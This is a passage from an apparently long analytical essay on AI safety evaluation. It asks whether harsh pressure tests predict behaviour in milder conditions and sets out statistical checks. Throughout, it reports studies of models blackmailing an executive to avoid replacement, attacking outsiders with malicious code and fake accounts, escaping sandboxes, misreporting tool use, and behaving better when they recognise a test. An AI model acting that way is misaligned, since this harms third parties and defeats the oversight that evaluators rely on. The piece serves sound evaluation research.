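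Breaking a rule in *GAIN* is not always wrong. The researchers deliberately chose imperfect rules, and an experienced employee might reasonably break one to replace the broken product. The people also answered questions about imaginary bonuses, which may tempt them less than real ones.

Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, measured the effect of pressure on a task where professional standards give more guidance on how to respond. The experiment covered twelve *settings*, each combining a model, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, with a particular amount of reasoning. The model plays an auditor who estimates how much money a manufacturer should set aside, for example to cover unpaid debts. In one case, the manufacturer has recorded $850,000 and the audit team expects about $1.95 million. After the model gives its estimate, somebody disagrees without new evidence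 and asks it to reconsider. Auditing standards give no weight to such an objection from the client.

When the senior partner on the audit challenged the estimate, the average shifted significantly in nine of the twelve settings. Estimates from the GPT-6 settings and Claude Opus 5.5 moved almost exclusively towards the more cautious figure. When the client's finance chief pushed for a smaller reserve, the GPT-6 settings, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never gave way, and the 95% upper limit on their combined rate of giving way was below 2%. Human auditors in earlier studies tended to yield to both superiors and clients.

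Wang then added a temptation, in which the partner mentioned that the model was a favourite for promotion or the finance chief mentioned a job opening at the company. Control versions had a sentence of similar length about something irrelevant, such as a meeting moved to Thursday. The temptation made the models move less towards the challenger's position in all twelve settings, significantly in seven, even though a demand with a bribe attached should rank higher on a pressure scale than the demand alone. The average reduction was 5.8% of the gap between the client's figure and the audit team's, or about $64,000 in the example. The share of cases that the models referred to a superior rose by 41 percentage points.

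Praise may explain part of this reduction. Both hints praise the model, and an earlier filler sentence that praised its work also made it change its estimate less. Compared with that sentence, the temptation significantly reduced these changes in only four settings. The rise in referrals is better evidence that temptation had an effect, because the irrelevant sentences did not produce it.

These results are evidence against using harsh tests to clear a system for milder conditions. On the same scale, Gemma 4 with reasoning gave way 43 points less when the challenger added a temptation than when the challenger simply disagreed. An evaluator who tested only the temptation version, assuming it was harsher, would have badly underestimated how much the model gives way to simple disagreement.

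Both experiments test each pressure only as present or absent, so they can show a reversal but not where on a scale it begins. Ozer and Nti and Chen and colleagues used scales with more levels and found hill-shaped results. Neither result is firm enough to establish that extreme pressure makes agents behave better, but they don't support the assumption that the response keeps rising with pressure.

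### When wording matters more than pressure

An ordering of pressures is useful only if it still holds after small changes in how evaluators present them. In *PropensityBench*, changing the forbidden tool's name often had a larger effect than all twelve pressure messages. One tool was called force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access in one version and enable_direct_log_access_mode in another, although it did the same thing in both and the instructions gave the same warning about its consequences. The table compares the effects of the pressure messages and of such changes, in percentage points.

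| Model | Added by twelve pressure messages | Added by a harmless-sounding name |
|---|---:|---:|
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 43.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.6 | 34.9 |
| o3 | 8.3 | 29.9 |
| GPT-4o | 41.4 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.1 | 0.9 |

For the first three models, a test with mild pressure and a harmless name could be more severe than one with extreme pressure and an alarming name. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the names hardly matter, so no single ranking of tests by both pressure and name would suit all five models.

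Misuse rose unexpectedly at level 11, then fell at level 12. On average, 1.3% of all misuse occurred at level 10, 2.2% at level 11 and 1.4% at level 12. Eight of the twelve models misused the tool more often at level 11 than at level 10, although fewer sessions were still running. Something about the level 11 messages other than their place in the order, perhaps the sender or the particular threat, seems to have mattered.

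*Knowledge After Collapse* found that different wordings of one kind of pressure shifted results by 13 to 29 points. It also varied the timing. The pressure had four steps: contradicting the model, asserting a false answer confidently, insisting on it, and citing an authority. Qwen 3.5 4B accepted the false answer 27.3 percentage points more often when these steps came one after another than when they arrived together at the end, although it had the same number of chances to respond in both versions. These experiments tested for factual errors, not broken rules, but an evaluator writing pressure messages for a coding agent also has to choose their wording and timing.

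Suppose a company's coding agent cheats in 20% of sessions when the prompt mentions a one-week deadline and 12% when it mentions a one-day deadline. If rewording the first prompt can change the rate by 15 percentage points, the company cannot tell whether the shorter deadline or the wording reduced cheating. An apparent rise from 10% to 20% could also come from the wording if each deadline were tested with only one prompt. Testing several wordings for each deadline would help.

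### Why stronger pressure might work less well

Kawarada and colleagues suggest that training has discouraged models from acting in their own interest. A bonus for breaking a rule is a textbook conflict of interest, and models have probably seen many warnings about those. Wang's results fit this explanation. The models available only through their developers' services called the client's job offer a threat to their independence in almost every case. They were far less likely to call the partner's hint about promotion a threat, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The accountancy profession's code similarly lists employment with a client as a threat but not promotion within the firm.

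If the explanation is right, a model may recognise temptation more easily as the pressure increases. A blatant bribe could then cause less misbehaviour than a polite request from a colleague, and misbehaviour would be worst somewhere in the middle of the pressure scale. But none of these experiments compared models trained with and without examples of bribery, and Wang does not claim to explain the results.

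Models also don't reliably avoid actions they recognise as wrong. When Sehwag and colleagues asked their models directly whether policy allowed the forbidden tool, the models said it did not in more than 99% of cases. Sakib and colleagues' models judged 81 of 92 memes harmful in isolation, but acknowledged harm for only 49 of the same memes while trading under pressure. Training against obvious temptations may explain why some bribes fail, but it can't be a general protection against pressure.

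When a model has the option of asking a human, pressure can lead it to do that instead of breaking a rule. In *GAIN*, GPT-5 referred 31.3% of the basic cases to a superior and between 54% and 72% of those with added pressure. It followed the rule less often under pressure, as an a fortiori argument would predict. But it referred most of the decisions it would otherwise have made by the rule, with little change needed in its rate of rule-breaking.

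A test may exaggerate the danger of real use if the AI system cannot ask a person for help, and may understate it if the system can. Suppose a company's coding agent can call an engineer during a test and does so whenever the deadline is tight. Its low cheating rate would not show what it does when nobody answers. The company would need to test both situations and keep the results separate.

Very strong pressure can also make an agent give up. In *PropensityBench*, agents had shorter exchanges and tried the permitted tool less often at higher pressure levels. GPT-4o declared the task impossible to complete safely at about half of the levels it went through. If misbehaviour falls because agents stop working, their usefulness may fall too.

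People sometimes resist a demand that goes too far. Wang cites a study in which auditors generally moved towards the position of a client they felt close to, but some proposed larger corrections to the client's accounts when the pressure became excessive. The researchers thought the auditors would go only as far as they could reasonably defend. A model trained on human writing might have learned a similar limit, or it might treat such an extreme situation as a likely test.

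### Are some models simply harder to corrupt?

Susceptibility to pressure may be a general trait, in which case a few tests would be enough to find the models that resist it. *PropensityBench* gives this idea some support. Across its six kinds of pressure, Claude Sonnet 4 used the forbidden tool in 7% to 17% of sessions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 74% to 82%. For the twelve models tested, the correlation between misuse under time pressure and misuse under threats to the agent's continuation is 0.99, calculated from the published rates. Testing these models with deadlines alone would have ranked them in nearly the same order as testing them with threats of replacement.

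The correlation partly comes from the test design. The six kinds of pressure share the same scenarios and tools, and on average 35% of a model's misuse happened at level 0, before the kinds of pressure differed, so it counts equally towards all six. The agreement might be much weaker with more varied tests. Even changing the tools' names altered the ranking of the models. With alarming names, o4-mini used the forbidden tool about half as often as o3-mini (16% against 33%), but with harmless names it used it more often (59% against 51%).

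*GAIN* shows that the effect of pressure can also depend on its kind. People broke rules most often when a superior or colleague encouraged it, at 33.4%, while leading models responded to pressure mainly by referring decisions to someone more senior. Gemma 3 could treat an executive's instruction as a reason to break a rule, but it broke rules less often when offered personal gain than when under no pressure. A developer who tested it only with offers of personal gain would have learned little about how it responds to executives' instructions.

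More importantly for the a fortiori argument, a correlation between models does not show how any one model responds to pressure. Suppose three agents cheat in 10%, 30% and 60% of sessions with a week left, and in 5%, 15% and 30% with an hour left. The rates at the two deadlines are perfectly correlated, and the agents rank in the same order at both. Yet every agent cheats half as often under the tighter deadline. With a cut-off of 20%, the positive form would be wrong about the second agent, which is above the cut-off with a week left and below it with an hour left. The company could safely use the one-week test to choose the most honest of the three, but not to decide whether any of them would cheat more in an emergency.

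## Do systems behave better when a harsh test looks like a test?

An agent that cheats less under extreme pressure may have noticed that the situation looks staged. Real engineers seldom threaten to shut down a coding agent for missing a deadline, but safety tests often include such threats. Raising the pressure therefore makes cheating more tempting, but it also makes the session easier to recognise as a test. If the agent behaves better whenever it recognises a test, these effects push the cheating rate in opposite directions. Temptation may have the larger effect at first and recognition later, in which case the measured rate rises and then falls.

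### How recognition bends the curve

Let v(s) be the agent's cheating rate at level s when it believes the session is real, u(s) its rate when it recognises a test, and q(s) the share of test sessions in which it does so. Evaluators then measure

p(s) = (1 − q(s)) · v(s) + q(s) · u(s).

Suppose v(s) matches the rates of the first invented agent, and the agent cheats in only 1% of the sessions it recognises as tests.

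| Level | Cheats when it believes the session is real | Recognises the test | Measured cheating rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 3 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 4 | 35% | 68% | 12% |
| 5 | 55% | 91% | 6% |

The last column contains the second invented agent's rates. The two agents could therefore be the same one, tested once in outages that convinced it and once in outages that did not.

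If the agent almost never cheats when it recognises a test, the measured cheating rate falls whenever the share of sessions it mistakes for real ones shrinks by a larger factor than the temptation grows. Temptation grows by a factor of 1.75 between levels 3 and 4, so the measured rate drops between those levels once the agent mistakes fewer than about 57% of the sessions for real ones.

This weakens the negative form most. The company would see the agent's low rate at level 5 and wrongly clear it for level 3. A mistake about the mild condition is more dangerous than one about the harsh condition, because the agent finds the mild condition believable and the company will encounter it more often.

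The positive form holds up better. If recognising a test never makes the agent cheat more, then p(s) ≤ v(s). If temptation also never falls as pressure rises, a measured rate of at least c at the weaker level s gives

c ≤ p(s) ≤ v(s) ≤ v(t)

for any stronger level t. An agent that cheats in a mild test will therefore cheat at least as often in a harsher situation that it believes is real, even if a harsher staged test shows nothing. A pass at t puts no such limit on v(t), just as a failed attack does not prove that a better attack would fail.

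### Suspicious tasks and suspicious surroundings

The UK AI Security Institute tried to measure what makes a system recognise a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recognition caused by the task from recognition caused by the environment, such as an implausible user or a tool that returns obviously fake results.

They started with records of the institute's own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They summarised the tasks in those records and had models carry out the same tasks in a simulation, where another language model played the user and made up the tools' responses. Since the tasks were the same, any differences between the simulated and real transcripts had to come mainly from the environment. When shown one transcript of each kind, the most successful model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, identified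 the simulated one 62% of the time. Most of the models tested scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers then used the same simulation for tasks that gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research. One task was to help make a model less inclined to preserve itself. All the models tested could still distinguish these transcripts from ordinary use, and their explanations often mentioned the high stakes and sensitive subject. In some versions, the research would change the model doing the work, which generally made Opus 4.5 more suspicious.

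That supports the first half of the mechanism, that higher stakes lead to more suspicion. It can't support the second half, that suspicion reduces misbehaviour, because the researchers found no confirmed sabotage in any version. The models also didn't mention tests in most conversations. Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1% of cases with reasoning switched on, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. Many of those mentions were passing thoughts, and the model then carried on as if the situation were real.

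The two kinds of awareness undermine a fortiori arguments in different ways. Suppose the coding agent passes at level 5 only because an outage with an hour left sounds too dramatic to be true. It would be just as suspicious of a live outage, and would cheat in about 6% of those too. The test result would therefore apply to live outages at level 5, but still not to those at level 3. Now suppose the agent recognises the test because the file dates are wrong. In a live outage the dates would be right, and the agent would cheat in 55% of sessions. Better simulation can fix this second problem by correcting the dates, but not the first, because the outage would still be just as dramatic.

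### When a model says that it is being tested

The best-known comparison is in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025). In its scenario, an AI agent that handles a fictional company's email learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to replace it. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs in which it said the situation was a test.

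A gap that large could easily reverse a response curve. If a harsher version of the story led the model to recognise a test in 80% of runs instead of 20%, and changed nothing else, the overall blackmail rate would fall from about 45% to 16%.

But the comparison is correlational, because the researchers sorted the runs by what the model said and did not control whether it believed the scenario. Whatever led the model towards blackmail in some runs may also have led it to call the situation real.

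A later incident gives more reason for caution about such statements. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked people who had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, while referring to its targets as "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether it attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated.

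The researchers took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it about the situation. After about four additions, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

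This is causal evidence because the researchers chose what information the model received. That information changed its answers but not its attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that every clearly invalid reason the model gave for its view of the maintainer supported the conclusion that he was simulated, which would have justified carrying on. They suspect a kind of motivated reasoning, in which the drive to finish the task shapes the stated belief. If so, sorting runs by stated belief may partly sort them by what the model was already going to do. However, the new runs were also simulated, and the model may have had suspicions it did not state.

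### Newer models behave better and suspect more

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises to see how often they would attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. The later Anthropic models did so far less often: 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and never for Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the later models considered this much more often. The institute therefore could not tell whether Anthropic had made its models safer or only better at spotting this kind of test.

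A single model's awareness of being tested can also grow during training. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that it rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. A developer that repeated the same harsh test throughout such a run might see misbehaviour fall only because awareness had grown.

Anthropic's figures for its newest models suggest that test awareness is not the whole explanation. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment that the model had to escape to solve most of the tasks. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by the LessWrong writer cheema, collects figures from a separate set of audits, in which a judge model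 used readings of the model's internal states to decide whether test awareness had shaped a choice.

| Model | Used credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Audits in which awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Opus 5.5 escaped about a sixth as often as Mythos 5.1, although their awareness scores were almost the same. Mythos 5.2 had a higher awareness score than Opus 5.5 but escaped about as often. The two columns come from different tests, so awareness in the sandbox may have followed another pattern. Still, anyone who attributes the whole improvement to awareness has to explain why escape rates do not consistently fall as awareness scores rise.

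cheema objects that Anthropic reports how often awareness shapes a choice without estimating in which direction, or by how much, it changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. This is a fair complaint. A model that suspects a test in 43% of audits and behaves the same either way would be easier to predict than one that suspects a test in 5% and behaves well only then.

### Turning awareness down

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) sets out a causal chain in which cues such as a prompt's wording affect evaluation awareness, and awareness affects behaviour. For tests that put a system under pressure, the chain needs another link, because a threat of shutdown can also affect behaviour directly. Making the threat milder changes both the system's temptation to misbehave and its awareness of being tested, so it can't show how much each one matters. To separate the two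 effects, evaluators need to change the system's awareness while keeping the prompt the same.

Anthropic came close to testing this with Claude Opus 4.6 by inhibiting the internal activity that represents evaluation awareness. According to Anthropic's report, as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some misbehaviour in automated audits, especially cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse, but had limited effects on other evaluations. Anthropic concluded that the model might be somewhat more willing to assist with misuse in deployment than its tests suggested.

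Anthropic also offered a more reassuring explanation. Reasoning about whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. A request for help with a cyberattack looks suspicious whether it comes from a tester or a criminal, so the same reasoning would presumably occur in real use. Inhibiting that reasoning would then remove a defence that also works outside tests. This is the task-driven awareness described in the institute's case study, and it does not make a harsh test a misleading guide to behaviour under equally harsh real conditions.

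As thezvi notes, the intervention reduced how often the model mentioned being tested but had much less effect on its unspoken awareness. The full effect of awareness could therefore be larger than the experiment's results suggest.

Language models may often recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of this in six open-weight models. They compared prompts from an honesty test with prompts from real conversations. Given one of each, the best internal signal they found in each model picked out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, though this may partly reflect differences in style or subject between the two sources. A judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of the models' responses to the honesty test, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses would show awareness.

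Pushing the models' activations towards the "test" side made them talk more about being tested, so the signal can influence their output. This is a good reason not to treat a model not mentioning tests as proof that it believes a situation is real. But Heidari and colleagues did not measure whether the push also made the models behave better, so their results don't show that the hidden awareness affects behaviour.

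The causal evidence suggests a smaller effect than the blackmail comparison does. Anthropic changed the model's internal activity and found modest increases in some misbehaviour, whereas sorting the blackmail runs by what the model said produced a gap of nearly 49 percentage points. The models and tests were different, so the causal effect in the blackmail scenario could still be larger. None of these experiments varied awareness at several levels of pressure, which would directly test the rise-and-fall mechanism.

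### When recognising a simulation makes behaviour worse

A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may conclude that nobody can get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues call this *simulation awareness* and distinguish it from recognising a test of alignment. For example, a model could think that a cybersecurity exercise is simulated, as these usually are, without suspecting that anyone is grading its restraint.

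OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case. In 89% of runs in the institute's simulated exercises, its reasoning described its tool results as fabricated. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* that it tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They think simulation awareness may have driven some of this. In ten scenarios chosen because they often provoked attacks, they added one line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Runs with unsanctioned actions fell from 26 out of 50 to 4 out of 49. Both versions were equally artificial, so artificiality alone cannot explain the attacks.

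If recognising a test can make a system behave worse, the measured rate p(s) is no longer a lower bound on v(s), and the positive form may also fail. For example, an agent might cheat in a mild staged test because it thinks no customer exists, but stay honest in a harsher live outage.

Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model's output states that nothing is real. A model that too readily treats situations as simulated is also dangerous in real ones. Mythos 5 attacked real people in July, and its output similarly described them as not real.

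### Can a safe test ever look like dangerous use?

Some of the cues that reveal a test come from careless design and can be fixed. Others may be unavoidable because a test must be safe, and evaluators can't give an untrusted agent real power over a bank or a hospital to see what it does. A capable agent could therefore behave well until it had power that no sensible tester would grant.

A system could behave better in tests than in real use without being good at recognising tests in general. Suppose an agent cheats only when it is certain that customers are waiting, and otherwise stays honest. It would look honest in every staged repair. It might also mistake most live outages for tests, but it could still do serious damage in the few it recognised as real.

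*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) separates this strategic dependence on cues from incidental dependence, in which a model has merely learned habits that fit the format of tests. More varied tests should help with incidental dependence, but if the dependence is strategic, no finite set of tests can distinguish an honest agent from one that is honest only when cues of testing are present.

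A test's realism is hard to check for a similar reason. The institute could compare its simulations with real transcripts because its staff had already used Claude Code for ordinary work. It had no transcripts of models with a real chance to sabotage safety research, and collecting them would have meant taking the risk the test was supposed to assess. Near-chance results on ordinary tasks therefore show only that the simulation is convincing for ordinary tasks.

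Current models cannot necessarily use such differences reliably, even when they exist. In one of the simulated exercises by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 examined the security certificate of the code-hosting site GitHub, reasoned that no test could have a genuine one, and concluded that it had reached the real site, but the certificate was part of the simulation. In another run, the model concluded that the certificate and everything else were fake. A more capable model might make fewer mistakes of this kind.

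OpenAI builds tests from real conversations that users had with an earlier ChatGPT model. It cuts each conversation off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). Because the conversation up to that point is real, it contains few of the usual signs of a test.

They checked this by asking GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts as tests or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real use. For the rebuilt conversations, the rates on this and two other measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. The traditional tests included ordinary mathematics and coding, so a test does not have to be harsh to be recognisable. Many were obvious from their format,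 such as exam-style questions.

The researchers also compared this method's forecasts with the rates observed after release. Over three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the test environment and the real one.

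Tools make such differences hard to avoid, because an agent's next step may depend on files and websites that have since changed. In a separate experiment with records of OpenAI employees' coding sessions, the researchers had a language model simulate the tools. Another model then tried to pick the real session from each pair of real and simulated sessions, and it wrongly chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

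This is strong evidence that tests can look very much like everyday use, at least to the models that judged them, but weaker evidence about rare catastrophes, which even a very large sample can miss. Williams and colleagues add that old conversations may never give a new model the chance to use its new abilities.

With this method, the company would not need the negative form for the coding agent in the cases where that form is least reliable. It can recreate last year's ordinary repairs from its records and count how often the agent cheats, so it doesn't have to infer from a staged emergency how the agent behaves with a week left. It will have far fewer records of repairs with an hour left, and none of outages in which the agent had powers that the company has not yet given it.

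## How to check that a response rises with test strength

Suppose the company can now safely replay old outages at all five deadlines. Before extrapolating from any of these tests, it should check whether its coding agent cheats more as pressure rises. An experiment can answer that for one agent and one scale, and people who disagree about a fortiori arguments in general could still accept the result.

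### Designing the experiment

The company first chooses one scale for test strength, here the time left before the deadline. It also writes down what counts as cheating, the highest rate it will tolerate and how many sessions it will run. If it made these choices after seeing the results, it could make almost any curve look reassuring. The repairs, tools and supervision should be the same at every deadline, so that a change in cheating cannot come from a change in the work.

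Next, the company checks that the levels differ in strength, because the obvious scale can be the wrong one. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which sets out a protocol for AI evaluation, found this with deliberately introduced faults. Traffic, roughly how much use the changed part received, predicted the results better than how much of a component's definition the fault changed. Deadlines could mislead in a similar way if the agent works much faster than people do, so the share of the available time that a repair needs may be a better scale. The company can also check whether the agent responds to the deadline at all, for example by running fewer commands before it hands in its work.

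The levels should differ in little else, unlike those in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where only the harshest messages contained insults.

An experiment with two levels of test strength cannot show a response that rises and then falls, and one with three will show it only if the middle level is near the peak. The company therefore needs several intermediate levels. It should also use several wordings at each level, for example ten prompts with 20 sessions each instead of one prompt with 200, because wording alone can shift the results.

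The company should also measure how believable each level is. It can mix replays with records of real repairs and ask a separate model to pick out the replays, as the AI Security Institute and OpenAI did with their simulations. It should calculate a result for each deadline, because an average could hide that only the one-hour replays look staged.

Researchers should save the strongest test level for last and write down their prediction for it before running the test, because a curve drawn afterwards can be made to fit any result.

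### What zero failures prove

Some levels may produce no cheating at all, but the true rate could still be above zero. If the agent cheats with probability p in each session, the chance of n honest sessions in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n log(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

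p ≈ 3/n.

After 200 sessions without cheating, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.5%, by the *rule of three*.

The rule is less accurate for small samples. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, the evaluator wrongly admitted none of 20 components, for which the exact upper bound is 13.9% and the rule gives 15%. The researchers had set a tolerance of 20% in advance, so this counted as a pass. When they counted components separately under each operating regime, they found no errors in 54 results, which gives a bound of 5.4%. They treated that count as descriptive, and the 54 results were not independent because they came from the same components.

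Published safety results often have this problem. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), one OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result was a count of tasks, with 30 attempts allowed at each. Neither count can be used directly as n in the formula. A reported rate of 0% may not mean zero failures if the developer rounded it.

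The company would face the same difficulty if its 200 sessions were ten attempts at each of 20 repairs. An agent that cheats on a repair once is probably more likely to cheat on it again. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size,

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of attempts per repair and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same repair. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the 200 sessions are worth about 71 independent ones. Zero failures would then give an upper bound of about 4.2% instead of 1.5%.

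The bound also depends on how well the evaluators detect cheating. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly investigators looked for side effects whenever a trial reports none. If the company's reviewers notice only 60% of cheating, the upper bound on the cheating rate is 2.5% after zero detected cases in 200 independent sessions.

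A clean result on a benchmark of 520 prompts is useful for ruling out common failures but nearly useless for ruling out rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a benchmark of this size. Suppose a model's rate of harmful answers is either 1% or 0.5%, and both are equally likely before the test. A clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to about 43%.

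### Five deadlines, 200 sessions each

Suppose the company runs 200 sessions at each deadline and gets the following results. All the figures are invented.

| Level | Time left | Sessions with cheating | Measured rate | Best curve that never falls |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | No deadline | 2 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | A month | 6 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | A week | 15 | 7.5% | 4.5% |
| 4 | A day | 9 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
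| 5 | An hour | 3 | 1.5% | 4.5% |

If the company had tested only level 5, it would have measured a rate of 1.5%, with a 95% upper bound of about 3.8%. With a tolerance of 5%, it would have approved the agent for urgent repairs and then, by the negative form, for all the milder deadlines. But the agent cheats five times as often with a week left. More sessions at level 5 would only have made the company more confident in the 1.5% figure.

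The last column comes from *isotonic regression*, which finds the curve closest to the measured rates among all curves that never fall. The usual method is to pool adjacent violators. The company works up from level 1 and, whenever a rate is lower than the one before it, replaces both with their average. The rates rise from level 1 to level 3, so they stay as they are for now. The rate at level 4 is lower than at level 3, so the company pools the two levels, giving 24 cases in 400 sessions, or 6%. The rate at level 5 is lower than 6%, so the company adds that level to the pool, giving 27 cases in 600 sessions, or 4.5%. This is higher than the 3% at level 2, so the procedure stops. De Leeuw, Hornik and Mair extend the method to repeated measurements in *Isotone Optimization in R*, and the company would need that extension if it ran the same repairs at every deadline.

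Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) prove in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* that no other non-decreasing curve has a smaller squared error than the fitted one. The method is therefore a good way to smooth out chance dips when the true response never falls. Here, though, it flattens the peak. The fitted curve cuts the rate at level 3 from 7.5% to 4.5%, which is within the company's tolerance, and triples the rate at level 5.

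A large misfit is a useful warning. Hardy and colleagues find faulty benchmark questions by measuring how well a rising function of one question's scores explains the variation in another's. For the five cheating rates, the best rising curve explains only about 35% of the variation between levels. The company should publish the measured rates next to any fitted curve so that readers can see such gaps.

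### Testing for a reversal

Many standard tests for a trend would also miss the peak. *Two Sample Order Free Trend Inference with an Application in Plant Physiology* (2016) traces *order-restricted* tests to work by Bartholomew in 1959. These tests compare the hypothesis that all the groups have the same average with the hypothesis that the averages change at least once and never reverse direction. Neither hypothesis covers averages that rise and then fall.

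A test of this kind finds a significant rise in the invented results. An agent whose cheating did not depend on the deadline would produce such strong evidence of a rise only about 2% to 4% of the time, depending on the version of the test. The company could correctly conclude that the deadline makes a difference, but not that cheating keeps rising.

To look for a reversal, the company can instead test the hypothesis that cheating never falls as test strength increases, by measuring how far the observed rates are from the best-fitting curve that never falls. If the agent's cheating rate were flat, a misfit this large would occur about 3% of the time, and if the rate rose, it would occur even less often. This is fairly good evidence that the rate falls somewhere.

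Researchers often fit a quadratic curve to check whether a response rises and then falls, but this method is unreliable. Simonsohn (2018), in *Two Lines*, gives the example of a logarithm, which always rises, but more and more slowly. A quadratic fit may bend downwards at the end to match the slowdown, and in some circumstances it will wrongly indicate a reversal every time. Simonsohn recommends fitting one straight line to the low values and another to the high ones, then checking whether their slopes have opposite signs.

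An earlier version of the method, published on the blog Data Colada, uses the quadratic curve only to find the peak. For simplicity, suppose the company splits its results at level 3, where the measured rate is highest. Cheating rises by an average of 3.25 percentage points per level up to level 3 and then falls by 3 points per level. With three evenly spaced levels and equal numbers of sessions, the slope of the second line depends only on the rates at its first and last levels, so the company is comparing 15 cases in 200 at level 3 with 3 in 200 at level 5. If the true rates were equal, a drop at least this large would occur about 0.3% of the time.

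The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the company picked level 3 after seeing that it had the highest rate. Five levels form ten pairs, so a cautious correction multiplies the probability by ten, to about 3%. The company could avoid the correction by running 200 fresh sessions at each of levels 3 and 5 and analysing only those sessions.

Holding back level 5 also makes a correction unnecessary, because the company chooses the comparison in advance. The best-fitting rising curve for levels 1 to 4 has a rate of 6% at levels 3 and 4. If cheating never falls as the test gets stronger, the company should expect a rate of at least 6% at level 5, or at least about 12 cases in 200 sessions, but it finds three. If levels 3 to 5 all had the same true rate, a count this low at level 5 would occur less than 1% of the time.

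Even this experiment is rather small. If the true rates equalled the measured ones, comparing levels 3 and 5 with the correction for ten pairs would detect the reversal only about 60% of the time. All these calculations also assume that the sessions are independent. If the company reuses a few repairs or prompts, it should count how many of them show the reversal, because treating 200 sessions as independent would overstate the evidence.

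A significant reversal may still be caused by a flaw in the test. Hardy and colleagues list ambiguous questions and scoring errors among the reasons results may not rise as expected. Perhaps several prompts at level 3 don't say clearly whether the agent is allowed to edit a check, and the reviewers count each edit as cheating. The company should read the 15 transcripts before it looks for a psychological explanation.

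Measurements of believability may also change the interpretation. Suppose the agent recognises none of the replays at level 3, 40% at level 4 and 80% at level 5, and never cheats in a session it recognises. Dividing the measured cheating rates of 7.5%, 4.5% and 1.5% by the share of sessions the agent believes are real (1, 0.6 and 0.2) gives 7.5% at every level. The whole decline would then come from the agent recognising staged sessions. In practice, the separate model's guesses are an imperfect measure of what the agent recognises, so this calculation is better for checking whether staging could explain the decline than for estimating the real rate.

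### Counting broken precedents

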